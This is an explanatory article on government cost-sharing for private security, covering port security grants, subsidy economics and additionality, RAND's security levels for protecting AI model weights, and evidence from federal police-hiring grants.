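# Public grants and cost-sharing for private security: ports, transit, hospitals, utilities and AI developers

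## What it means for government to share the cost of private security

In public cost-sharing for private security, a government pays part of the cost of protecting property it does not own. The property may be a port terminal, a bus station, a hospital's computer network or an electricity substation. The owner keeps control of the site and usually keeps the equipment. The government's contribution can be cash, a tax break, permission to charge customers more, or the use of public guards and buildings. Governments usually justify the expense on the grounds that an attack on a private site can also harm people outside it, and that the owner has little commercial reason to spend money on their safety. The United States has run such a program for ports since 2001, and think tanks now propose similar support for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI).

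### The path of a port grant

Suppose a public port authority wants to spend $400,000 on cameras and a new fence around a container terminal. The U.S. Code's *Grants* section for ports caps the federal share at 75 percent of a project's cost and lists fencing, gates and video surveillance among the things the money may buy. The federal government can therefore pay up to $300,000, and the port authority must pay at least $100,000.

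Congress appropriates the money. For fiscal year 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) expected to distribute $95 million in about 200 awards of between $18,000 and $3.5 million, according to its notice inviting applications, *Fiscal Year 2026 Port Security Grant Program (PSGP)* (2026). The port authority had until July 24 to apply. It had to justify the project in writing and attach a detailed budget that showed its own share in cash. Money from other federal grants does not count towards that share, and neither do most routine running costs.

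The Captain of the Port, the Coast Guard officer responsible for security in the harbor, leads the first review. Reviewers give the project 0, 1, 3 or 9 points based on how far it closes a gap in the port's defenses. A national panel then checks the result. Its members come from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of DHS that runs the program, and from other agencies. The panel adds 20 percent to the score of a project dedicated to a national priority, such as cybersecurity or the protection of crowded places. Projects from public bodies gain another 10 percent. FEMA weighs the scores against the terrorism risk of each port area, and the Secretary of Homeland Security makes the final choice. DHS planned to announce the awards by September 30, 2026.

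The port authority has 60 days to accept the award. FEMA must finish reviewing how construction could affect the environment or historic sites before it releases any funds. The port authority then invites competing bids. If the fence counts as infrastructure, the port authority must buy American-made steel unless FEMA waives the rule. It must also avoid the surveillance equipment that Congress barred in a 2018 defense law. The port authority files a payment request, with supporting documents, only after the contractor has installed everything and sent an invoice. FEMA should pay within 30 days if it finds the request in order. All of this has to happen by August 31, 2029.

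Recipients can take years to withdraw grant money after it is awarded, a step grant officials call drawdown. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Port Security Grant Program* that ports had drawn down only about a quarter of the nearly $1.7 billion awarded for fiscal years 2006 to 2010.

DHS asks a for-profit company that runs the terminal next door to pay 50 percent of the cost, so the company would receive $200,000 for the same fence. Its share drops to 25 percent if the Captain of the Port certifies that the project benefits the whole port, as a shared camera system might. The familiar 75 percent federal share thus applies to public bodies, nonprofits and projects that benefit the whole port.

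### The instruments, and who finally pays

The port program combines several distinct instruments. A simple cash grant is money that the owner does not have to repay or add to, so taxpayers bear the full cost. A matching grant requires the owner to pay a fixed part of the project's cost, called the match or cost share. Taxpayers pay the rest, and the owner passes its own part on to customers where it can. Under reimbursement, the owner spends first and claims the public share back afterwards. Taxpayers pay the same amount, but the owner has to finance the work in the meantime.

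A payment bonus with a later penalty adjusts payments that a government already makes. A public insurer such as Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans, can pay hospitals more if they adopt certain protections by a set date, and after that date pay less to hospitals that have not adopted them. Taxpayers fund the bonus, and hospitals that miss the standard lose income through the penalty.

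A regulated-rate incentive applies to companies whose prices a public commission sets, mainly electricity and gas utilities. The commission lets the utility add its security costs to customers' bills, often with an extra profit to encourage the spending. It may also let the utility treat the expense as a regulatory asset, deferring the cost, recovering it over several years and earning a return on the unrecovered balance. If a utility spends $5 million and recovers it in five equal yearly parts with a 10 percent return, customers pay back the $5 million plus $1.5 million in returns on the shrinking balance. Because customers pay through their bills, the cost does not appear in any government budget.

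With a tax credit, the government takes less tax from a company that has spent money on security. A 30 percent credit on a $400,000 fence costs the treasury $120,000, which other taxpayers cover through higher taxes or fewer public services. A company that owes no tax gets nothing from an ordinary credit, so these credits help profitable firms but do little for a struggling rural hospital.

In-kind support means the government provides land, buildings, guards, computing or services instead of cash. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a good deal of it for AI companies. Under its plan, the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack the companies' systems every quarter to find weaknesses, and intelligence agencies would warn the companies about foreign operations against them. Taxpayers pay for such help through the agencies' budgets,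 and the amount is hard to trace because the companies receive no direct payment.

### Whether the money adds anything

Additionality is the extra security spending, or the extra protection, that exists only because of the subsidy. As a ratio, it is the extra total spending divided by the public money paid. Crowding out is the fall in the recipient's own spending that the subsidy causes. One formula connects the two:

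additionality ratio = 1 − (fall in the recipient's own spending ÷ public money paid)

Everything depends on what the owner would have done without the grant. For the port authority with its $400,000 project and $300,000 of federal money, three illustrative cases look like this:

| Without the grant, the port authority would have bought | Own spending without the grant | Own spending with the grant | Extra total spending | Additionality ratio |
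|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $100,000 | $400,000 | 1.33 |
| The cameras only | $250,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | 0.5 |
| The cameras and the fence | $400,000 | $100,000 | $0 | 0 |

The terminal and the paperwork look the same in all three cases, but in the third the federal government has in effect given the port authority $300,000 to spend on something else.

A larger match raises the maximum spending that a public dollar can bring about. At the 50 percent rate for private firms, a $200,000 grant can support a $400,000 project, a ratio of 2. But a larger match keeps out owners who cannot raise the cash, a danger that GAO saw in the port program when DHS was slow to decide on waivers. The ratio also measures only spending, so a camera that nobody watches counts as much as one that leads guards to an intruder.

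Port grants give some reason to take the bottom row of the table seriously. Under the U.S. Code, they may pay for compliance with facility security plans, which terminals covered by the federal maritime security rules must have whether or not they receive a grant. Some of the money may therefore buy what the owner would have had to buy anyway.

Supplanting is the legal term for using public money to replace funds that the recipient had already set aside for the same purpose. In its *Supplanting Guide Sheet*, the Department of Justice (DOJ) applies the term to a state or local government that cuts its own funds for an activity because federal funds are available or expected. A second version of the guide sheet gives the example of an organization that had budgeted local money for four vehicles and then bought them with federal money. If a question arises, the grantee has to show that it reduced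 its own funds for some other reason. DOJ can suspend or end the grant if it discovers supplanting.

Crowding out is the broader of the two ideas. If a port authority leaves a fence out of its budget because it hopes for a grant, it has let public money displace its own, but an auditor will find no budget line that it cut. For the 2026 port grants, DHS has no maintenance-of-effort rule, which would require recipients to keep up their earlier level of spending, but it does refuse to reimburse security expenses from before the award.

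The argument for public funding rests on external loss, which is the harm a security failure does to people other than the firm that failed. If an explosion at one terminal blocks the shipping channel, neighboring terminals lose business, importers wait for their goods, and nearby residents may be injured. The terminal's owner bears only part of this loss. DHS roughly accounts for the rest when it halves a private operator's match for a project that benefits the whole port. But a subsidy may not help even where there is an external loss, because the owner may already spend enough for its own reasons to protect everyone else too.

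### Model weights and the five security levels

For an AI company, the asset to protect is a file containing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the nonprofit research organization RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of that time. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. The thief also needs only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

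That bargain explains much of a foreign state's interest. A state with the stolen weights could use the model for its own military, intelligence or hacking work, without the restrictions and monitoring that the developer places on customers. IFP adds the risk of sabotage, in which an adversary plants a hidden flaw in an American model to use in wartime. The flaw would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the loss would be almost entirely external.

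RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal AI model weights, from attacks on outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker a system should withstand.

| Level | Attacks that the system should withstand | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
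| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attempts of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions | The most capable states, at full effort |

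Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL2 the company keeps the weights only on servers and brings in outsiders to test its defenses. At SL3 it gives fewer people access and makes them work through software that hinders copying. At SL4 it isolates the storage and installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

The upper levels rest on less settled judgment than the lower ones, because RAND's experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what weaker attackers can do. RAND offered the levels as guidance, not as a standard that a company could pass or fail. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They define an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly" thwart the most capable states, which is more cautious than the "likely" in RAND's definitions of the first four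 levels.

These levels matter for public money because of what they cost to reach. A state that has already built its hacking tools can reuse them on the next target for little extra, while the defender has to guard against all of them at once. IFP judged that no existing facility could make full use of a frontier AI system and also defend it at SL5, and that private companies were unlikely to build one without government support. It estimated that full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars but gave no breakdown. IFP made these claims in an essay arguing for that support, and the essay shares at least one author with the RAND scale.

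Even perfectly secure storage would protect only part of what a developer knows. The methods behind a model, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* treats separately, exist in source code, documents and people's heads. An employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

Whether any of these subsidies is worth its price depends on whether the money buys protection that would not otherwise exist and on what the public gets in return. Whether the subsidy for the port authority's fence bought extra protection depends on what the port authority would have built with its own money. The public's return includes a safer harbor for the neighbors, progress reports twice a year and a right for DHS to inspect the records, but the port authority owns the fence. Under IFP's plan for AI, the government would instead own the SL5 sites and run them in partnership with private companies.

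## Why firms spend too little on security, and when a subsidy changes that

To predict what an owner would spend on security without a grant, economists usually assume that a firm stops spending when another dollar would save it less than a dollar. Such a firm deliberately leaves some risk in place. If part of the damage would fall on other people, it leaves more risk than the public would choose, because it counts only its own losses. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) describes this as rational underinvestment.

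### What a firm spends on its own account

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published the standard model of this choice in 2002. A firm holds information that an attacker could steal or damage. It knows how much it would lose, how likely a breach is if it spends nothing more on security, and how fast that likelihood falls as it spends. Each extra dollar does less good than the one before. The firm picks the level of spending that makes this total as small as possible:

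firm's expected cost = security spending + (chance of a breach × firm's loss from a breach)

Gordon and Loeb analyzed two families of curves linking security spending to the chance of a breach. For both, a firm's best level of spending never exceeded about 37 percent of the loss it would expect if it spent nothing. Under a looser assumption about the curves, the best level can approach the whole expected loss.

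More vulnerable systems do not always warrant more spending. The university's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007) used the model to advise that firms may earn a higher return by protecting information of medium vulnerability. Some systems are so exposed that an affordable improvement barely changes the odds of a breach. A grant program that funds the weakest sites may therefore buy less protection than one that funds the largest improvement per dollar.

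The rest of this section uses one worked example. It is an illustration with invented numbers and describes no real firm. A breach would cost the firm $100 million, and z is its security spending in millions of dollars:

chance of a breach = 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × z)

With no security spending, the chance of a breach is 50 percent. The first $5 million halves it to 25 percent, and the next $10 million halves it again. When the firm spends z million dollars, one more dollar lowers its expected loss by 10 ÷ (1 + 0.2z)² dollars. That saving falls to one dollar when z is about 10.8, so the firm spends $10.8 million and accepts a 15.8 percent chance of a breach. Its spending and expected loss total $26.6 million.

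### Adding the losses of outsiders

In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, added external losses to the model. They showed that the best level of spending for society exceeds the firm's own best level by at most 37 percent of the expected external loss.

Suppose a breach in the example would also cost outsiders $900 million. Each extra dollar of security would then save ten times as much in total as it saves the firm. At the $10.8 million the firm chooses to spend, the last dollar saves the firm one dollar and everyone else nine. Each extra dollar continues to save more than a dollar in total until spending reaches $45 million, which cuts the chance of a breach to 5 percent. Raising spending from $10.8 million to $45 million lowers the combined cost of security and expected losses from $168.9 million to $95 million.

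For some industries, a loss nine times the firm's own may be far too low an estimate. Farmer (2004), in *Homeland Security and the Private Sector*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, cited a Sandia National Laboratories estimate that an extreme accident at a reactor near Philadelphia would kill 75,000 people within a year and cost about $200 billion. Sandia assumed a full release of nuclear material, the worst weather and no emergency response, and some industry experts saw little danger. For electricity, Farmer expected the losses from an attack to be small, because utilities and their customers already prepare for outages and regulators let utilities charge for reliability.

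Even large losses to outsiders do not justify a subsidy if the firm already spends enough on security for its own reasons. Regulation or the threat of lawsuits may also have made the firm count some of those losses already. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) examined court cases to gauge how far the legal system makes firms do so.

Full legal liability would solve the problem in the example, since a firm that had to pay the whole $1 billion would spend $45 million on security. But a firm cannot pay out more than it has. If its assets and insurance came to $400 million, it would act as though a breach cost $400 million and would spend $26.6 million.

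### Lump sums, matching shares and a mandate

Suppose the government gives the firm $10 million that it must spend on security, and the firm already planned to spend $10.8 million of its own money on security. It spends the grant, adds $0.8 million and keeps the other $10 million. Total security spending stays at $10.8 million because the grant is fungible, meaning that the firm can use it in place of its own money.

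A $20 million lump sum is more than the firm wanted to spend on security, so total spending rises by $9.2 million even though the firm cuts its own spending to zero. If the government did not require the firm to spend the grant on security, the total would not rise.

A matching grant lowers the price the firm pays for security. When the government pays 50 percent, a dollar of security costs the firm 50 cents, so the firm keeps buying until another dollar of security saves it only 50 cents. Total spending rises about 60 percent, from $10.8 million to $17.4 million, but the firm pays only half of that, so its own bill falls to $8.7 million. The public pays the other $8.7 million, of which about $2.1 million replaces money the firm would have spent anyway.

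| Policy | Total security spending | Firm's own spending | Public cost | Additionality ratio | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.8M | $10.8M | $0 | – | 15.8% |
| $10M lump sum | $10.8M | $0.8M | $10M | 0 | 15.8% |
| $20M lump sum | $20M | $0 | $20M | 0.46 | 10% |
| 50 percent federal share | $17.4M | $8.7M | $8.7M | 0.75 | 11.2% |
| 75 percent federal share | $26.6M | $6.7M | $20M | 0.79 | 7.9% |
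| 90 percent federal share | $45M | $4.5M | $40.5M | 0.84 | 5% |
| Mandate to spend $45M | $45M | $45M | $0 | – | 5% |

The $20 million lump sum and the matching grant with a 75 percent public share cost the public the same amount, but the lump sum adds $9.2 million of security and the matching grant adds $15.8 million. The lump sum pays for the first dollars of security, which the firm would have spent anyway, while the matching grant also lowers what the firm pays for each additional dollar of security.

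A firm will spend the socially optimal amount on security if the federal share of that spending equals the outsiders' share of the total loss. In this example, that is $900 million out of $1 billion, or 90 percent. The port program's 50 percent share for a private operator would therefore suit a terminal whose failure costs outsiders as much as it costs the owner, and a 75 percent share would suit one whose failure costs outsiders three times as much. The rule leaves out the cost of raising taxes, which is a reason for a lower share.

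The mandate and the 90 percent share produce the same security and the same $73.9 million gain for society as a whole, but they differ in who pays. In both cases, outsiders' expected losses fall by $97.3 million. The mandate leaves the firm $23.4 million worse off than if the government had done nothing. The 90 percent share leaves the firm $17.1 million better off, because it spends less of its own money and suffers fewer breaches, but it costs taxpayers $40.5 million.

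A government that knew the firm's figures could bring total security spending to $45 million at a lower cost than with a 90 percent share. It could offer the firm slightly more than $23.4 million on condition that total spending reached $45 million. The firm would accept, and its own spending would double to about $21.6 million, giving an additionality ratio of 1.46. Few governments know a firm's figures this well, and a firm hoping for a larger payment would have good reason to hide them.

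### When one firm's weakness lowers the return on another's spending

The worked example treats the firm in isolation, but a firm may exchange baggage or data with other firms, or share a building with them, and their carelessness can undo its precautions. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this problem using airlines that transfer luggage to one another. It cites the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. The bomb entered the baggage system in Malta and reached the flight in London through Frankfurt, and nobody inspected the bag at Frankfurt or Heathrow.

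In their two-airline example, an airline that does not screen its own passengers' bags has a 20 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a bomb and a 10 percent chance of passing a bomb to its partner. Screening costs $185 and stops only the bombs in an airline's own bags. If the partner screens, the airline screens too, because $185 is less than the expected loss of $200. If the partner does not, the airline's total expected cost is $285 with screening (the $185 plus a $100 risk from the partner) and $280 without it, so the airline does not screen.

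The two airlines can settle into both screening everything, at a cost of $185 each, or both screening nothing, at $280 each. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither airline would gain by changing its behavior alone. Each would prefer the cheaper outcome, but neither wants to be the only one that screens.

A small subsidy to one firm can lead others to invest too. If the government pays one airline $6 to screen, its cost falls enough that it screens whatever its partner does. The partner then faces no risk from transferred bags and screens without any payment. The $6 of public money leads to $370 of public and private spending, an additionality ratio of about 62. Heal and Kunreuther (2007) showed in *Modeling interdependent risks* that the smallest group of firms that can get all the others to invest is also the cheapest group to persuade. A grant agency in that position would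 do better to fund a few well-chosen firms than to spread its money evenly.

The result depends heavily on the cost of screening. If screening costs $250, an airline would rather accept a $200 risk than screen, even if the other airline screens. Both would still be better off if both screened, but the government would have to pay each airline at least $50 and continue paying to keep them screening.

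The problem is harder on computer networks, because one infected computer can infect every other machine on its network, whereas a bomb can destroy only one plane. Kunreuther and Heal found that the benefit to any one owner of protecting a machine shrinks towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. A grant that secures one small firm on a large network of mostly unprotected machines may therefore achieve almost nothing.

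Other measures can also get firms to invest in security without a subsidy. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that the airlines' trade association could require its members to screen bags, or that airlines that screen could refuse bags from those that don't. Where every firm would be better off if all of them invested, a regulation assures each firm that the others will invest too. Kunreuther and Heal also observed that airlines that could not afford screening, even if everyone adopted it, would resist such rules and ask the government to pay, as airlines had already done.

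AI developers face a related problem. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) warned that developers may hold back on security if they believe their peers are not investing in it, because a company that slows down to protect its systems may fall behind competitors that do not. A subsidy can pay for security equipment more easily than it can make up for the delay.

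### Why real grants depart from the example

The firm in the worked example buys security as a single good, but real grants usually pay for particular items, a restriction known as earmarking. Earmarking changes nothing if the firm had already planned to buy the item. If the grant covers only a backup control room that the firm would never have bought, nearly all of the spending is new. The agency then risks paying for something the firm was right not to want, so strict earmarking can raise additionality and still buy poor security.

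The effect of a subsidy also depends on how much cash the firm has. Suppose the firm in the example would gain by spending $10.8 million but can raise only $4 million. At that level of spending, its chance of a breach is 27.8 percent. The $10 million lump sum, which did not increase the richer firm's security spending, now adds $6.8 million. A 50 percent match adds only $4 million, because the firm runs out of money for its own half. A lump sum can therefore add more than a matching grant at a small clinic or a rural water system. A high federal share avoids much of this problem. At 90 percent, the firm's $4 million would support $40 million of security spending.

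Security also has to be bought in whole projects, because a partly built fence doesn't keep people out. Suppose the next improvement open to the richer firm is a single $10 million project that would lower its expected loss by $6.1 million. The firm will not pay for the project alone. It still declines with a 30 percent grant, which leaves it a $7 million bill, but goes ahead with a 50 percent grant, which cuts the bill to $5 million. The public then pays $5 million for $10 million of new security, a ratio of 2. A slightly larger grant can therefore be the difference between no project and the entire project, but once the firm has agreed, any further grant money only lowers the firm's bill.

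The prospect of a grant can also delay spending. A terminal owner who would pay $400,000 for a fence today may wait if a 50 percent grant could save $200,000 next year. With an even chance of winning, waiting is worth $100,000 to the owner, who will build now only if a year without the fence would cost more than that. During that year the neighbors also bear the extra risk, and if the application fails, no one has gained from the delay. The port program does not pay for work done before the award. This rule keeps it from subsidizing finished projects, but it also strengthens the reason to wait, because an owner who builds early gives up the chance of a grant.

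Protection at one site can also send attackers to another. Kunreuther and Heal used burglar alarms to show this. If a burglar chooses among ten identical houses at random, each house has a one in ten chance of being burgled. When one owner installs an alarm and puts up a sign, the burglar avoids that house, and the risk to each of the others rises to one in nine.

Hidden protection also benefits people who don't have it. Kunreuther and Heal cited research by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt on LoJack, a concealed device that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so it discourages car theft in general. Owners who installed it received less than 10 percent of the total benefit. By this reasoning, a government has a better case for subsidizing tools that expose or catch attackers than for subsidizing visible barriers.

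Displacement also changes the right size of the subsidy. If attackers who were turned away from the firm in the worked example did half as much damage elsewhere as they would have done there, the best level of spending would fall from $45 million to about $30 million, and the matching share needed to reach it would fall from 90 percent to 80 percent. Some attackers move on more easily than others. A criminal gang may settle for any hospital that will pay a ransom, while a foreign intelligence service may want one company's files and no others. Farrow and Szanton added displacement to the Gordon-Loeb model. Measuring how much extra protection actual grants have bought requires evidence from the programs themselves.

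### Who should bear the cost

Even where a mandate would achieve the same security without a grant, a government may have reasons to pay. One is that some owners cannot afford to comply. A public hospital ordered to spend $45 million it does not have may need to close a ward or ignore the rule. Another is that people other than the owner receive most of the benefit (nine-tenths of the savings in the worked example), and it seems reasonable to ask them to contribute. This argument is strongest where the attacker is a foreign state, since taxpayers already pay for defense against foreign states.

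In March 2024, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee called for tax deductions or grants to close the gap between what organizations spend on cybersecurity and what national security needs, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. The committee is a panel of industry executives that advises the president, and its members' industries would receive some of the money. The Department of Homeland Security argued, in a study under a 2013 executive order on cybersecurity, that firms may struggle to justify spending that yields no immediately measurable benefit, and that an incentive can give them a near-term return to offset the near-term cost. That helps explain why a firm might spend less than even its own interest requires. But if the problem is that managers underestimate the danger, a government warning could correct them for much less money than a grant.

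Opponents of subsidies argue that the polluter should pay. A company that stores toxic chemicals beside a town has created the danger and earns money from it. Farmer noted that when such a company doesn't bear the full cost of an attack, it has less reason to guard the plant, shrink its operations or move away. A rule or a tax can correct all three decisions, while a subsidy for guards corrects only the first and may even help keep the plant where it is.

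Suppose the firm in the worked example earns $40 million before it pays for security and breach losses. Those costs come to $50 million under the mandate, so the firm closes, but only $9.5 million under the 90 percent share, so it stays open. Even when it is well protected, the firm costs society $95 million in security and expected losses. If its only benefit is the owner's $40 million, the subsidy keeps open a business that costs society $55 million more than it provides. If the firm is a hospital whose patients would lose far more than $55 million if it closed, the subsidy is justified. The case for grants therefore depends on the service's value to the public as well as on the owner's inability to pay.

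Another objection is moral hazard, which Farmer used to describe firms' reluctance to protect themselves when they believe someone else will pay for the damage. If the firm in the worked example expects the government to cover half of its $100 million loss, it cuts its security spending from $10.8 million to $6.2 million, and the chance of a breach rises from 15.8 to 22.4 percent. Insurers deal with the same problem through deductibles, inspections and lower premiums for careful customers. A match works a little like a deductible, because the owner loses money on every wasteful purchase.

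A grant for prevention carries less of this risk than a promise of rescue, but it can still weaken the owner's effort. Kunreuther and Heal cited a model of fire departments by Peter Orszag and Joseph Stiglitz, in which more public spending on fire protection leads homeowners to spend less. If free public guards halved the chance of a breach at every level of the firm's own spending, the firm in the worked example would again cut back to $6.2 million. The chance of a breach would then fall to 11.2 percent, instead of the 7.9 percent it would have reached if the firm had kept up its spending.

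Kunreuther and Heal pointed out one advantage of a fine over a subsidy. A government has to pay a subsidy to every firm that responds to it, while a firm that complies pays no fine. Both tools require the government to estimate the external loss. If the firm in the example posed no danger to outsiders, a mandate to spend $45 million would waste $23.4 million, and so would a 90 percent grant. Mandates are a particular risk for small firms, which may be unable to spread the cost of compliance over many sales. Mitch and colleagues warned that strict security standards could favor well-resourced AI developers and keep smaller ones out of the market.

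Governments can combine tools. Farmer gave the example of airport screening, where airlines paid a fee and general taxes covered the rest. A government can likewise impose a standard and help some firms meet it. Once the government enforces the standard, a grant to a firm that could have complied anyway adds no security and only shifts the cost to taxpayers. But if a firm can raise just $4 million of the required $45 million, a grant may decide whether it complies or closes.

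## How to measure whether a grant added protection

A port authority that wins $300,000 towards a fence can later show an evaluator its receipts, the fence and its record of thefts. The receipts measure spending, the fence is a capability, and the thefts it prevents are avoided losses. Spending rises without adding any fence if the contractor doubles the price, and a longer fence does not prevent thefts if thieves drive in through the gate.

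For any of these measures, the evaluator has to estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the grant. Nobody can observe a port both with and without the money in the same year, so evaluators compare it with similar ports that received no grant.

### Why avoided losses are so hard to count

Suppose 200 ports receive grants and 200 similar ports do not. Each unfunded port has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious attack each year, and the grants halve that chance. Over ten years, the unfunded ports would suffer two attacks on average and the funded ports one. Even though the grants work, there is about a 39 percent chance that the funded ports suffer at least as many attacks as the unfunded ports. An evaluator would need about 235 years of records to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement with a standard statistical test.

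Murder is far more common than terrorism, but murder rates still vary too much to estimate a grant's effect on them precisely. *More COPS, Less Crime* (Mello 2018) studied federal police-hiring grants in 4,327 cities and towns with 142.6 million residents. It estimated that each additional officer prevented 0.11 murders a year, but this result was statistically significant only by a loose standard. The estimates for robbery and car theft had much stronger statistical support.

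*The Thin Blue Line* (2019) found a similar divide in schools that gained police officers through federal grants. The officers reduced some forms of violence but did not prevent shootings or other gun incidents. School shootings are so rare that a study could easily miss a modest benefit, and a drop in fights is weak evidence of how well an officer would stop a gunman. The officers also increased suspensions and arrests, with effects more than twice as large for Black students, so counting only avoided violence would leave out some of the program's harm.

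Data theft is even harder to count, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. A firm that buys better monitoring may report more breaches than before.

Evaluators can learn more by testing capability directly with staged intrusions. If guards stop half of the intrusions at unfunded sites and 80 percent at funded ones, about 40 tests in each group would usually reveal the difference. These tests can show whether grant-funded defenses work, but not how many real attackers would have come.

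### Finding a fair comparison

Comparing recipients with non-recipients can mislead. If DHS gives the most money to the ports at greatest risk, those ports may suffer more attacks than the rest even when the money helps. Researchers therefore look for cases where a rule determined who received the money, or where only a narrow margin separated recipients from non-recipients.

| Comparison | Data the evaluator needs |
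|---|---|
| Applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff | Scores and awards for all applicants, including the losers, and each applicant's own spending before and after |
| Eligible and ineligible owners | The eligibility rule, and both groups' spending for several years before and after the program began |
| Before and after a change in the match rate | Both rates, the date of the change, and spending by similar owners whose rate stayed the same |

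The cutoff method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, suits an agency that scores its applicants and funds the best ones until the money runs out. If the cutoff is 70, applicants with 69.9 and 70.1 are probably similar, but only one gets a grant. Researchers plot later spending against the score and measure the jump at 70. The method fails if officials can raise favored applicants' scores above the cutoff. It also reveals little about the highest scorers, who may have planned to build their projects anyway.

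When only some owners are eligible for a grant, researchers subtract the change in ineligible owners' spending from the change in eligible owners' spending. This difference-in-differences estimate assumes that the two groups' spending would have changed in parallel without the grant, so researchers check whether it did in the years before the program. The method also suits the federal payments for electronic health records, because some hospitals could not claim them.

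The same subtraction applies to a change in the match rate. Suppose Congress lowered private terminal operators' match from 50 to 25 percent and left the public ports' match alone. If private operators' security spending then rose by 30 percent and public ports' spending by 20 percent, the lower match would have added about 10 percentage points to the growth in private operators' spending, not the 30 that a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

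The police-hiring program normally required cities to pay 25 percent of an officer's cost, but it waived that share for grants awarded from 2009 to 2011. In 2009 its budget also rose from less than $20 million to $1 billion, during a recession. An evaluator who compared 2008 with 2009 could not separate the effect of the waiver from the effects of the larger budget and the recession.

Even a well-chosen comparison can mislead if a grant affects the sites that didn't receive one. Suppose two ports each suffer ten thefts a year, and new cameras at one drive three of those thefts to the other. The first now has seven thefts and the second has thirteen. Comparing the ports suggests that the cameras prevented six thefts, but the total is still twenty. Spillovers can also hide a benefit. *America's Seed Fund* (Cohen et al., 2026) reports that Energy Department grants to small firms can stimulate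 innovation at other firms in related fields. If those firms form the comparison group, the grants will look less effective than they are.

### How many officers a police grant adds

The federal Community Oriented Policing Services (COPS) program, which began in 1994 and paid up to 75 percent of each new police officer's cost for three years, provides some of the closest evidence on grants for protection. Evans and Owens (2007), in *COPS and crime*, followed 2,074 cities from 1990 to 2001 and found that police forces grew by 0.70 officers for every officer the grants funded. Cities with more crime received larger grants, but grant size was unrelated to earlier trends in crime or police numbers, which makes the comparison more credible.

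The 0.70 is measured in officers, so it differs from the additionality ratio, which is measured in money. If an officer costs $100,000 and the federal government pays $75,000, the city has to add $25,000. If the force grows by only 0.7 officers at the same cost per officer, total spending rises by $70,000. The city has then cut its own spending by $5,000 instead of raising it by the required $25,000. The additionality ratio is $70,000 divided by $75,000, or 0.93, compared with 1.33 if the city had added a whole officer.

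A grant can pay for additional officers even if the city's own spending stays flat or falls slightly. The Heritage Foundation's *After the 9/11 Act* claims that COPS grants failed to stimulate local spending, but that would not mean the grants added no officers.

The 2009 round allowed a sharper comparison because 7,272 police agencies requested $8.3 billion and only $1 billion was available. The COPS Office scored them on their finances, crime rates and policing plans. *The Effects of COPS Office Funding on Sworn Force Levels* (Cook, Kapustin and colleagues, 2017), which the COPS Office helped to fund, compared agencies on either side of the cutoffs. Scoring above a cutoff raised an agency's chance of a grant from about 1 to 98 percent and its number of officers per resident by 1.9 percent in 2009. The estimate for 2010 was similar but statistically uncertain, and those for the next two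 years were too imprecise to show whether the gain lasted.

Cook and colleagues also estimated that crime fell by about 5 percent in the following years. But when they measured change from an earlier starting point, violent crime appeared to fall in 2008, before any agency had received a grant. This suggests the agencies on either side of the funding cutoff differed in ways the scores did not capture.

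Mello rejected a pure cutoff design for the same grants because cities just above the cutoff were larger and had higher unemployment than those just below, and too few cities were near it. He instead compared changes from 2004 to 2014 among all high-scoring and low-scoring applicants, and found that the grants raised police numbers by 3.2 percent. Restricting the comparison to the 558 cities closest to the cutoff gave a similar but less precise estimate.

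The average grant in Mello's sample funded 1.7 officers per 10,000 residents, but the force grew by only about 0.8, or roughly half an officer for each one funded. He assumed that the extra officers stayed for four years, although the grant paid for three. On that assumption, the program added about 0.6 years of police work for every year it funded.

The evidence that grants raised police spending looks weaker than the evidence that they added officers. Mello found no measurable rise in police spending per resident in the cities with budget data. *Policing and Crime*, an earlier account of the cutoff study, put the increase near the cutoff at 0.8 percent. Cities may have saved on overtime or equipment, or the budget data may be too rough to show the change.

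Using a statistical model of earlier COPS spending, GAO estimated that in 2000, the program's peak year, it added about 17,000 officers beyond those that cities would otherwise have employed. Brookings' *More Cops* treated the 17,000 as officers the program had funded, and multiplied it by Evans and Owens's 0.7 to get 11,900. GAO's estimate already excluded officers whom cities would have hired anyway, so this calculation appears to subtract them twice.

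Cities that apply for police grants may already be planning to hire, so Weisburst's *Safety in Police Numbers* (2019) accounts for the decision to apply, using data from nearly 7,000 municipalities. It finds that a 10 percent increase in police numbers reduced violent crime by 13 percent and property crime by 7 percent. This supports the view that additional officers reduce common crimes, but the finding may not apply to foreign intelligence services, which behave differently from ordinary criminals.

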